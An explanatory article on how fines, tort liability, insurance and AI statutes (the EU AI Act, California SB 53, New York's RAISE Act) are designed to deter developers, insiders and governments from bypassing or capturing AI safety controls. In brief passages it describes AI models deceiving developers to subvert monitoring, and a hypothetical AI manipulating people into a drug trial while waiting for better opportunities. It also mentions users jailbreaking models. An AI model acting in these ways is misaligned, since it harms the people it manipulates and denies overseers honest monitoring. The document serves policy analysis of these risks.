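# Penalties for Bypassing or Capturing AI Safety Controls: How They Are Designed and Whether They Deter Powerful Actors

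## What counts as bypassing or capturing a safety control, and what the law can do about it

Penalties for bypassing or capturing AI safety controls are the fines, prison terms, damages and court orders imposed on people and organisations that defeat an AI system's safeguards or take control of them for their own ends. People whose carelessness injures others have long had to pay damages, and AI companies have no general exemption. Since 2024, the European Union, California and New York have also passed laws that require the companies behind the most capable AI models to manage severe risks and report on how they do it, or face fines. Whether such penalties deter very rich companies or governments is an open question, and the answer depends partly on what the law is trying to stop.

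### Three layers of safety control

A safety control is any technical, organisational or public safeguard meant to keep an AI system from causing serious harm.

Technical controls sit inside the AI system or around it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help making a nerve agent. They also filter models' inputs and outputs, monitor users for signs of misuse, and keep the ability to shut a system down. None of these is reliable alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, finds that attacks on such safeguards succeed less often than they used to but still fairly often, which is why developers combine several.

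Organisational controls are rules and bodies within the company. The main one is the safety framework, a developer's published plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. OpenAI's framework, for instance, commits the company to halt development of a model that reaches the "critical" risk level until specified safeguards are in place. Another organisational control is a board committee that can delay a release. Frameworks began as voluntary promises, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly and that there is no standard outside audit of the new ones.

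People outside the company run public controls. A regulator can demand documents and seek fines. An outside evaluator tests models and reports what it finds, but usually has no power to punish. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes for this work, and in August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on research, testing and evaluation.

The laws mostly target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and define them by computing power or revenue. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million (text from the policy database AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

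### Bypass and capture

Bypassing a safety control means getting past it, switching it off, skipping it or misreporting it while it remains formally in place. Capturing one means gaining power over it, or over the people who run it, so that it serves whoever captured it.

Suppose a developer's safety framework commits it to testing, before every release, whether the model can help someone make biological weapons. The company bypasses this control if it releases a model without the test, or runs the test and misstates the result. A chief executive captures the control by filling the safety committee with loyal subordinates who waive the test whenever it would cause a delay. The committee still signs its approval for every release, including those of untested models.

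Capture can be harder to punish than bypass. Bypass leaves a discrepancy between what the rule required and what somebody did, which an auditor or a whistleblower can find. Capture can leave no such discrepancy, because the record shows that the control was applied and the action was approved. If the captor controls the regulator, there may also be nobody left who wants to bring a case.

A developer that openly rewrites its framework to drop the biological test is a borderline case. It has not bypassed the old control, which no longer exists, and it has not necessarily captured anything. SB 53 allows a large developer to make such changes if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A penalty for violating one's own framework therefore has force only while the framework contains substantive requirements.

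The idea of capture comes from the study of regulation, where the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them and have it run for their benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, quotes Stigler and adds that AI is especially prone to this because the technology changes fast, companies know far more than officials do, and money and expertise are concentrated in a few firms. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture more strictly. Regulation must move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the interest of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself", so an industry that merely benefits from a rule has not captured it.

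One of Carpenter and Moss's examples shows how hard it is to prove capture. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that had created a federal railroad commission. Olney reasoned that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and would grow friendlier to the railroads with age. "The part of wisdom," he wrote, "is not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it." Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen. Proving capture would require an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, a shift of policy away from that interest, and action by the industry strong enough to have caused much of the shift.

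Claims about AI seldom meet that standard. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, sorted the ways AI companies influence their own oversight into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, but they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. One of their two most common categories, "elusion of law", consists of violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. Much of this is law-breaking, and it counts as bypass when the law broken is a safety control. A prosecutor would handle it quite differently from lobbying, which is usually legal. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, call industry participation an important part of making policy, even though it can lead to capture. Evaluators face the same risk because they need the companies' cooperation to do their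 work. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) suggests leaving regulation to other agencies, so that an institute can stay close to industry without also having to punish it.

*Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on markets for private AI regulators, argues that a captured control may be worse than none, because it can act as a "smokescreen" that discourages decision makers from stepping in when they most need to. Carpenter and Moss would call this strong capture, and they think it is the rarer kind. In the mostly American agencies that their contributors examined, industry influence weakened regulation but still left the public better off than no regulation would have. Capture therefore comes in degrees, which makes it awkward to penalize, because a penalty needs a line between lawful and unlawful conduct.

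### Who does it

Four kinds of actor can bypass or capture a safety control.

The developer is the most obvious party that might bypass a safety control. It built most of the controls, bears their cost, and is the first to know when it has skipped one.

An outside user has no authority over the controls and has to bypass them by getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Many people do this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

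An owner or insider can bypass a safety control from within, sometimes against the company's own rules. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, gave users answers containing theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and said that its review process for such changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). Newsday reported that xAI had also blamed its staff in February that year, for an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. If xAI's explanations are right, an insider bypassed an organisational control, and a fine on xAI would have punished the company but not the person who did it. An owner can often also replace the people who run the control.

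Governments are the hardest case, since they also write and enforce the penalties. A government might press a developer to remove a safeguard for its own purposes, or keep a regulator in place but stop it from acting. Birhane and colleagues cite the current US administration's halt to oversight of Meta's alleged misuse of financial data as an example of a government weakening rules. But a change in enforcement policy after an election is not capture by itself, and the test of intent and action still applies. Some laws also exclude government activity. SB 53, for example, leaves the federal government's lawful activity out of its definition of catastrophic risk.

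An AI model can also bypass its own controls. SB 53 requires developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring. A model cannot pay a fine or go to prison, so the legal duty and any penalty fall on the developer.

### The legal tools

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, separate three points at which the law can act on a developer. It can set safety rules in advance, punish a breach of those rules whether or not anyone was hurt, and make the developer pay once harm has happened. The tools below differ in when they apply and, just as much, in who is able to use them. The details vary from country to country.

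| Tool | What it does | Who can bring it |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | Takes a sum of money for the state, without a criminal conviction | A regulator or government lawyer; under SB 53, only California's Attorney General |
| Criminal penalty | Fines or imprisons the offender, after a trial with a higher standard of proof | Normally a public prosecutor |
| Damages in tort | Makes the wrongdoer pay for an injury | The injured person or company |
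| Injunction | Orders someone to do something or to stop; disobedience brings further penalties | A public authority, or a private party whose rights are under threat |
| Disgorgement | Takes away the profits of unlawful conduct, whatever the victims lost | Usually a regulator, sometimes a private claimant |
| Market exclusion | Withdraws or restricts a product, or bars it from sale or use | A regulator or ministry with a specific power to do so, sometimes through a court |

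Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, already covers AI developers without any new statute. Under the ordinary standard, negligence, a developer pays damages if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, it pays even if it took all due care. American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts could conceivably treat frontier AI development the same way, but note that courts are reluctant to add new activities to this category.

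In negligence cases, courts also treat a breach of a safety statute, or of common industry practice, as strong evidence of carelessness. A developer that bypasses a control may therefore face a civil penalty first and a damages suit based on the same facts later. But the victim may struggle to prove what caused the harm. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, that person may never learn that AI was involved or whose system it was. Capture is even harder to reach through negligence law, because a safety committee that defers to the developer injures nobody until something goes wrong.

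Private people do have some other legal options. Under SB 53, employees who work on severe risks can ask a court for an injunction if their company retaliates against them for reporting a danger. That protects the people most likely to notice a bypass, but leaves the penalty for the bypass itself to the Attorney General.

### Deterrence, compensation and prevention

A penalty deters when the prospect of it changes someone's decision. General deterrence is the effect of a threatened or imposed penalty on everyone who might break the rule. Specific deterrence is its effect on the punished party's later conduct. The European Competition Authorities, in *Pecuniary sanctions imposed on undertakings for infringements of antitrust law* (2008), name both as the crucial objective of fines on companies that break competition law. They also favour raising the fine for a repeat offender, reasoning that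 the earlier fine evidently failed to discourage it. One effect can occur without the other. A company that has just paid a large fine may become careful while its rivals conclude that they will not be caught, or the rivals may be deterred while the offender treats the fine as a cost it has already absorbed.

Compensation aims instead to repay the victim. Damages both compensate and deter, since the fear of a lawsuit can make a company careful, but they do so imperfectly. A company cannot pay more than it has, so van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law gives a developer no financial reason to guard against harms so large that the damages would exceed the company's worth. Frontier AI laws are mainly about such harms. A civil penalty for skipping a test can deter before anyone is hurt, but it pays the victims nothing.

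Physical prevention, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, does not depend on the user's decision to obey. Deterrence works only if the actor knows about the penalty, thinks it reasonably likely, and cares about it enough to give up the gain, which is why economists multiply the size of a penalty by the chance that it will be imposed. Some legal tools both prevent and deter. Market exclusion takes a product away from people who might misuse it, and the fear of losing a market may deter the developer months earlier.

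### What "well-resourced" means

SB 53 requires a state agency to review each year whether the law's definition of a large frontier developer still fits "well-resourced" companies. Revenue is a sensible statutory test, but it captures only part of what matters for deterrence. For that purpose, an actor is well-resourced if it can pay penalties, litigate, lobby or leave the jurisdiction.

Ability to pay is the most familiar of these. The European Competition Authorities warn that a fine tied only to sales in the affected market may fail to deter a large firm with many other products, and they allow higher fines for such firms. Firms can also use litigation to cause delay and to shape the law. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that frontier developers may be rich enough to influence tort law across many courts and jurisdictions. Lobbying acts earlier, by influencing the rule or the people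 who will enforce it. Birhane and colleagues report that Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 US elections. Musk had many interests besides AI policy, but the sum is 250 times SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation.

Exit means avoiding a penalty by moving, withdrawing from a market, or keeping people and assets out of the jurisdiction. A company with no staff or property in a country can ignore a fine there as long as it does not need that country's customers. Governments seldom need to exit, because foreign courts generally have little power to make a state pay, and a state may be able to change its own laws.

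## Economic theory: how large a penalty must be to deter

The standard economic model of deterrence treats breaking a rule as an ordinary choice. The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968, that people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by using their time and money lawfully. He thought that offenders have the same basic motives as other people but face different costs and benefits. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell later developed his model into a general theory of law enforcement. The model probably fits companies better than burglars, since companies employ people to calculate costs and benefits.

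### The expected penalty

Call the gain from breaking a rule g, the penalty F, and the probability of having to pay it p. A company that breaks the rule collects g for certain and pays F with probability p, so on average it ends up with g − pF. If it complies, it gets zero. A risk-neutral company, meaning one that cares only about the average and not about how widely the outcomes vary, therefore complies when

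p × F ≥ g

The left side is the expected penalty. Dividing both sides by p gives the smallest penalty that deters, which is g/p.

Suppose a developer can gain $200 million by skipping a safety control, perhaps by releasing a model two months sooner, and has a 1-in-10 chance of being penalized. To deter the developer, the penalty must be at least $200 million divided by 0.1, or $2 billion. Even a $400 million fine, twice the gain, would have an expected value of only $40 million, leaving the developer $160 million ahead on average.

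Disgorgement alone fails for the same reason. If the state takes back the $200 million in one case out of ten, the developer still keeps $180 million on average. The state would have to demand another $1.8 billion, which brings the total back to $2 billion.

A probability of 0.1 is plausible because p is the product of several chances. Somebody has to notice the breach, a regulator has to bring a case, the regulator has to win, and the judgment has to survive an appeal. If the chances of those steps are 40, 60, 60 and 70 percent, p is about 10 percent.

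A regulator can also base the penalty on the expected harm from the breach, h. Setting F at h/p makes the expected penalty equal to h. If skipping the control creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $500 billion disaster, h is $500 million, and with p at 0.1, F should be $5 billion. A developer that would gain $200 million from the breach will then comply, but one that would gain $700 million will still skip the control. In Becker's theory it should, because the gain is larger than the harm. Becker wanted to minimise the total loss to society, including the cost of police and courts as well as the damage done, and he asked how many offences a society ought to permit.

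In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, George Stigler (1974) objected to this part of the theory, asking what evidence there was that society places any positive value on what a murderer or arsonist gains from the crime. Legislators who forbid the release of an untested model presumably do not intend to let developers release it by paying a fine. In practice, the two targets conflict only when the gain (g) exceeds the harm (h). When the harm is larger, which is the usual reason for having a rule, a penalty of h/p is more than enough to secure compliance.

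Some proposed penalties are poorly matched to both the harm a breach could cause and the violator's gain from it. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have capped the civil penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of training the model, excluding labour. The law professor Gabriel Weil objected in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024) that training costs may have little to do with how dangerous a model is. They may also have little to do with the gain from a breach. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the cap would have been $100 million. If violators had a 10 percent chance of being penalised, a penalty of that size would deter only breaches worth less than $10 million.

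For a risk-neutral company, only the product of p and F matters, so a 10 percent chance of a $2 billion fine deters exactly as much as a 50 percent chance of a $400 million fine. Becker noticed that a state could therefore save money by employing very few investigators and imposing very large fines on the few offenders it caught, since investigators and judges cost money while a fine only transfers it. This strategy faces several obstacles, including that judges and juries are reluctant to convict when the penalty seems disproportionate, and that offenders cannot pay more than they have.

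### Why being rich is not enough

In Becker's model, a fine can deter a company that can easily afford it, contrary to what people often say, as long as the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose two companies, one worth $10 billion and the other $3 trillion, could each gain $200 million by skipping a safety control. If the penalty is $3 billion and the probability of incurring it, p, is 0.1, the expected penalty is $300 million, so either company loses $100 million on average by breaking the rule. The fine is small relative to the larger company's worth, but the gain is even smaller. Critics who call a particular fine a cost of doing business may well be right, but in this model that is because the expected penalty is lower than the gain.

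Size does matter indirectly. A two-month head start is worth more to a company with a billion users than to one with a thousand, so g tends to grow with the company. A rich company can also hire better lawyers and appeal for longer, which lowers p. A fine that could ruin a small firm may deter its owners more than its average cost would suggest, while a giant can treat the same fine as one risk among many. These are decent arguments for a turnover-based fine, whose cap is a percentage of the company's worldwide annual revenue. Revenue is only a rough stand-in for the gain, though, and can be badly wrong when a company with little revenue is racing for a very valuable position.

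### What weakens the threat

A legal cap on the penalty for a violation can make deterrence impossible. Since p cannot exceed 1, a cap below g keeps the expected penalty below g however good the enforcement is. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so it could not deter the $200 million breach even if detection were certain, unless the Attorney General could prove about 200 separate violations.

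Delay also shrinks the penalty, though less visibly, because the developer collects its gain now and pays later, and money paid later is worth less. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a $2 billion fine due in five years is worth about $1.24 billion today, so the expected penalty falls from $200 million to $124 million and the breach becomes profitable again. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a tort claim can take several years or even decades to reach a final judgment, though they add that the threat of drawn-out litigation can itself make companies careful. Charging interest from the date of the breach would offset most of the effect of delay.

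The probability of punishment, p, is likely the weakest part of the formula when it is applied to AI. If p is 1 percent, the $200 million breach requires a penalty of $20 billion. Weil expects it to be extremely hard to prove that a developer's precautions were inadequate when nobody had yet thought of better ones. Capture can lower p further. As p approaches zero, the required penalty grows without limit, so a legislature cannot solve the problem by raising the cap on penalties.

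Stigler pointed out that punishing companies that obeyed the rule also weakens deterrence, because it reduces the benefit of complying. If a careful developer faces a 2 percent chance of a mistaken penalty, obeying the rule lowers its risk of being penalized by only 8 percentage points instead of 10, and the penalty in the example has to rise from $2 billion to $2.5 billion to deter equally well.

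This analysis treats the company as one person, but managers make the decisions and shareholders pay the fines. Suppose an executive owns 0.1 percent of the company and will earn a $5 million bonus if a model ships by December. Her share of a $2 billion fine is $2 million, and at a p of 0.1 she expects to lose $200,000, so a fine large enough to deter the company is far too small to deter her. A founder who owns 20 percent expects to lose $40 million and has much more reason to avoid the fine. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) raises a related problem with rare disasters. Managers stay in a post for a few years and answer to investors every quarter, so they may have left before the company has to pay. Personal penalties for executives are one possible remedy.

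### Harm larger than the company

Some companies can cause harm that exceeds everything they own, which makes them judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages they might owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who causes an injury of $100,000. He loses $30,000, just as he would if the injury had been $30,000, so the other $70,000 of harm doesn't affect what he does. Shavell's corporate example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build a plant that it should not have built, and it may also run the plant too carelessly.

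In Shavell's model, the best level of care for society minimises x + a(x)L, where x is the cost of care, a(x) is the probability of an accident given that care, and L is the loss. If a risk-neutral company has assets y, smaller than L, and has to pay for any accident it causes, it minimises x + a(x)y instead. The further y falls below L, the less care the company takes.

Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets has a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. A $500 million precaution would cut the chance to 0.9 percent. This would reduce society's expected loss by $1 billion, so the precaution is worth its cost. But even under strict liability, the developer can pay no more than its assets, so its expected liability would fall only from $1 billion to $900 million. It would be spending $500 million to save $100 million, so it does not take the precaution.

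Under negligence, by contrast, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing if the court regards it as part of reasonable care. Its expected liability falls from $1 billion to zero, so spending $500 million on the precaution is worthwhile. Shavell proves more generally that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence, because a careful party escapes liability entirely instead of only making it less likely. This advantage depends on the court knowing what reasonable care is, which is difficult when AI developers are still working that out themselves. Negligence also does nothing to stop a company from engaging too much in an activity that remains dangerous when done carefully.

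Whether the biggest AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. Trout finds little sign that they are, given their enormous assets, but his benchmark is the largest loss that commercial insurers would cover, which he puts at no more than $20 billion. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider catastrophes that kill thousands of people, and Weil considers one that kills a million. Smaller frontier companies are more clearly at risk of being judgment-proof. Trout cites studies of environmental liability, including Judson Boomhower's 2019 work on drilling, as strong empirical evidence that companies take more risks when they can't pay for the damage.

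Shavell considered several remedies. A minimum-assets rule keeps out companies that could not pay for the harm they cause, but it also keeps out companies that would willingly pay for the average loss and could not cover only the worst one. Courts can make a parent company pay for harm its subsidiary causes, which works if the parent has money and can control what the subsidiary does. The state can prescribe safety measures directly, as far as it knows which ones to prescribe. It can also threaten prison, which can deter people who have no more money to lose.

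### Weil's reply: make developers pay for near misses

Weil thinks tort law can provide much of the deterrence if courts or legislatures change it in two ways. One is to hold frontier developers strictly liable, because he considers negligence too narrow. If a driver hits someone with an SUV, the court asks whether he was speeding or drunk, not whether he needed such a big car or should have made the trip. Weil expects that courts also won't ask whether a company should have trained or released a powerful model that nobody fully understood. A developer that followed every standard practice could then cause a disaster and owe nothing.

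His other change, proposed in *Your AI Breaks It?*, is meant for harms too large for anyone to pay for. Weil would allow punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug, fails to find enough volunteers honestly, and manipulates people into joining. Some of them suffer severe side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But the case shows that the developer released a system willing to deceive and coerce people, and a more cunning such system might have waited for a better opportunity. Weil would make the responsible company pay for that risk too.

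The arithmetic resembles Becker's. A catastrophe that kills a million people, at $10 million a life, does $10 trillion of damage, which no court could collect. If there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, courts can charge $10 billion for each, and over time developers pay for the full risk. If there are only ten, the charge for each would have to be $1 trillion, which the developer again could not pay. Weil gives the same two ratios and concedes that his scheme is unlikely to work at the lower ratio.

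That concession matters because nobody knows the true ratio. The systems Weil fears most would behave well until they could do serious damage, so they would produce few warnings. Near misses count only if they end in a judgment, so if victims win one case in ten, 1,000 near misses count as 100. Huge damages for near misses would also give developers a strong reason to hide them or settle quietly.

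Courts would struggle to set these damages because they would have to put a price on a disaster that did not happen, and Weil acknowledges that the methods for doing so do not exist yet. Judges are also reluctant to extend strict liability, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that they sometimes find ways to limit damages they consider enormous or indeterminate. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards far above nine times the ordinary damages will be constitutional, and Weil's formula could easily call for thousands of times the ordinary damages.

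A more common complaint is that strict liability would stifle innovation. Weil answers that developers would pay only for the harm they cause, so a model whose benefits exceed its risks should remain worth building. This is right in theory, but it assumes that developers can collect most of the benefits they create. Safety research is a clear exception because competitors can copy the results for free, so Weil suggests prizes and subsidies for it. He also accepts that some harms, such as election interference, have no obvious plaintiff, and that it would be very hard to sue a company for the consequences of speeding up everyone else by publishing its methods.

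In a 2024 letter to California lawmakers about SB 1047, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, preferred holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes to enforcement before any harm. Weil's objection is hard to answer. The threat of liability cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or disable the courts, because the developer could not pay the penalty or the courts could not enforce it.

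### Compulsory insurance

If a company cannot pay for the harm it might cause, the state can require it to buy insurance that will. The insurer bases the premium on the risk, so the company pays a little every year even if no disaster happens, and it can lower the premium by being careful. Weil wants this requirement for dangerous models, partly because a reckless developer would then have to persuade a more cautious insurer to cover a model before releasing it.

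This works only if the insurer can tell who is careful. Shavell shows that if insurers can observe care, compulsory full insurance leads companies to take the right amount of it. If insurers can't, the premium is the same either way and the insurer pays for everything, so a company has no financial reason to take any care. It would have been more careful uninsured, with its own assets at stake. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, reaches the same two conclusions. Inspectors can easily check whether a factory has installed sprinklers, but it is much harder for outsiders to establish whether a frontier developer has looked hard enough for dangerous abilities in a new model.

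Trout's paper tries to work out when the good effect outweighs the bad one. He works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research but would presumably benefit from a mandate. For AI, he finds insurance most promising for catastrophes that hurt third parties, because bystanders, unlike customers, can't punish a company for selling a bad product. Ordinary policies also tend to exclude nuclear or radiological harm, warlike acts and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on each claim, so the economy is mostly uninsured against AI catastrophes.

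Trout acknowledges, however, that insurance would do little about judgment-proofness among the largest companies. A start-up with $500 million to lose that must buy $20 billion of cover has to take account of harms 40 times larger than before. A $20 billion policy has no such effect on a company that already has $100 billion to lose, and a $1 trillion catastrophe would still far exceed its assets and cover combined. Trout argues for insuring these companies because insurers might help with other problems, such as overconfident founders and too little spending on shared safety research. He does not try to measure how much they would help, and the record he reviews is mixed. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for research, while others have underpriced risks to win customers or helped them hide information.

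He recommends a mandate that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages the few large developers to share a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. He would forbid pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure. A developer with a captive insurer would assess its own safety and set its own premium, which comes close to capture in the sense used here. In a mutual, each developer at least has to pay for the others' carelessness, so it has some reason to watch them.

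Insurance also can do little against deliberate bypass. Insurers cover accidents but generally not intentional wrongdoing, and Trout remarks that they will never replace the police. An insurer might still make a safety control a condition of cover and refuse to pay if the developer skipped it. The developer would then bear the cost, and all the limits already described would apply.

### Races for an enormous prize

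In the examples so far, the gain from a breach was fixed and fairly modest, but it can be far larger when developers are racing each other. Suppose a developer believes that the first company to build a much more capable system will earn $2 trillion, and that skipping a safety control would raise its chance of being first by 5 percentage points. The expected gain from skipping the control is $100 billion. With p at 0.1, the penalty would have to be $1 trillion to deter the developer, more than almost any company could pay. The penalty would have to be this large even if the developer overestimated the prize, because its decision depends on what it expects to earn.

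In a race, each developer's choice also depends on the others'. The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Tom Lenaerts and co-authors have studied this with evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread through a population when players copy those who do well. In *To regulate or not* (2019), pairs of developers race through W rounds towards a prize, B. Safe players pay for precautions in each round. Unsafe players skip them and move s times as fast, but run a risk, r, of a disaster that wipes out their winnings. Conditional players stay safe only as long as their rival does.

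The players also share a smaller benefit, b, in every round, in proportion to their speed. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that buyers find out about an unsafe player and refuse its product, so that it loses the benefit for that round. This resembles market exclusion, and it can deter unsafe play when the race is long and b matters. Suppose unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and precautions cost a tenth of b. Against a safe rival, an unsafe player earns 0.6b a round, while a safe one earns 0.4b after precautions. A one-in-three chance of exposure makes the two equal. But if the race is short and B is huge, losing a few rounds of sales hardly matters.

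The short race with a huge prize is also where the case for punishment becomes complicated. Counting only the prize B, two safe players each win half the time after W rounds, so each earns B/2W per round. Two unsafe players finish s times sooner and escape disaster with probability 1 − r, so each earns (1 − r)sB/2W. Both players therefore earn more if both are safe only when r is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe player facing a safe one takes the whole prize unless disaster strikes, so a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe will choose safety only when r is above 1 − 1/(3s).

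With s at 1.5, those thresholds are about 33 and 78 percent. When the risk of disaster lies between them, both developers would be better off if both were safe, yet each has a reason to cut corners, so sanctions can help both. Above 78 percent, fear of disaster is enough to make developers act safely without sanctions. Below 33 percent, sanctions leave developers worse off because they slow innovation that was worth its risks. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) calls this over-regulation of beneficial innovation and warns against punishing unsafe conduct unconditionally.

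That warning deserves some caution because the models use the players' own payoffs as the measure of social welfare, and a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. This is why a 30 percent chance of disaster can count as acceptable. If the harm also fell on outsiders, as it would in the cases that frontier AI laws address, the range in which punishment does damage would shrink and might disappear. No one has measured s or r for real developers. The models are better evidence that the effect of a penalty depends on the level of risk than of the level that separates harmful penalties from useful ones.

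One way around the problem is to punish only broken promises. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), developers can agree to act safely, and only those who break the agreement face sanctions. Developers have reason to sign when the risk makes mutual safety worthwhile, and can otherwise stay out. The sanction slows the violator, and to some extent the party that imposes it, so it directly affects the speed that developers care about in the race. SB 53 similarly penalises large developers for violating frameworks they wrote themselves, but its penalties are monetary and developers cannot opt out of having a framework. A voluntary scheme also fails if the public wants safety and developers do not, since developers can decline to promise anything.

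### Small breaches and large ones

A penalty large enough to stop a breach can still be badly designed if it is the same for every breach. In Stigler's example, a thief who will lose his hand for stealing $5 may as well steal $5,000, because the larger theft carries no extra punishment. Economists call this extra punishment for doing something worse marginal deterrence.

Suppose a developer can gain $20 million by cutting a required test short, or $200 million by skipping all its tests, and each breach carries an expected penalty of $15 million. The company will skip all the tests, because doing so gains it another $180 million without increasing the penalty. To discourage it from choosing the larger breach over the smaller one, the expected penalty for skipping all the tests must be at least $180 million higher than the penalty for cutting one short. The same applies to a developer that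 has already missed the deadline for reporting an incident. If the expected penalty for concealing the incident is no higher than the penalty for reporting it late, the company has no legal incentive to come forward.

Stigler concluded that both the penalty and the chance of detection must increase with the seriousness of the offence. This matters more when a company can commit repeated breaches. If each breach has a 10 percent chance of being punished, a company that commits ten has a 65 percent chance of being punished at least once. If every breach carries the same penalty, the company therefore does better to commit one big breach than many small ones.

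This conflicts with Becker's idea of saving on investigators and imposing very large fines. If minor breaches already attract the largest fine a company can pay, the state has nothing left to threaten for major ones. A developer with $100 billion loses the same $100 billion whether its model does $200 billion of damage or $2 trillion.

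## What AI statutes and bills make developers pay

By December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had enacted penalties for frontier developers that break AI safety rules. Only the EU and California could already impose them, because the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. Members of Congress had also proposed several bills with larger penalties. These laws and bills punish similar conduct but calculate penalties so differently that the same breach could cost a developer $1 million under one and hundreds of millions under another.

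### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two main penalty clauses. Article 99 applies to most companies that make, sell or use AI systems, and national authorities enforce it. The highest fines under it are for banned practices, such as using AI to manipulate people into harming themselves. These fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3 percent.

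Article 101 of the EU AI Act matters most for frontier developers because it covers developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they break the rules intentionally or negligently. A developer risks a fine if it fails to assess and reduce a model's systemic risks, gives the Commission misleading information, or refuses to let evaluators examine a model. The Commission gained this power on August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

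Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Ignoring such a demand is itself a breach under Article 101. Being shut out of the EU market could easily cost a developer more than the fine. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue that earns a quarter of it in the EU would lose $2.5 billion in sales over six months, about four times the highest fine it could face under Article 101.

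### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) penalizes four breaches by a large frontier developer under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*: failing to publish or submit a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, failing to report a critical safety incident, and failing to follow its own safety framework. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the Attorney General can sue. The state does not have to prove intent or carelessness, although the bill excuses statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

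This penalty clause applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk. A start-up with billions in funding, a very capable model and few paying customers could ignore those duties without owing anything under the clause.

Earlier California proposals set much higher penalties. The vetoed SB 1047 tied them to training costs, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that the cap would have been 10 percent for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the penalty for a second violation could have reached $300 million. Amendments to SB 53 cut its cap from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

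New York also lowered the penalties in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and she signed the amended version in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

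The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* punishes the same four breaches as California's law and also rules out private suits. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, where California allows 15 days. Large developers must also file a statement naming their owners and a contact before they operate a frontier model in New York. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than a thousandth of any large developer's annual revenue.

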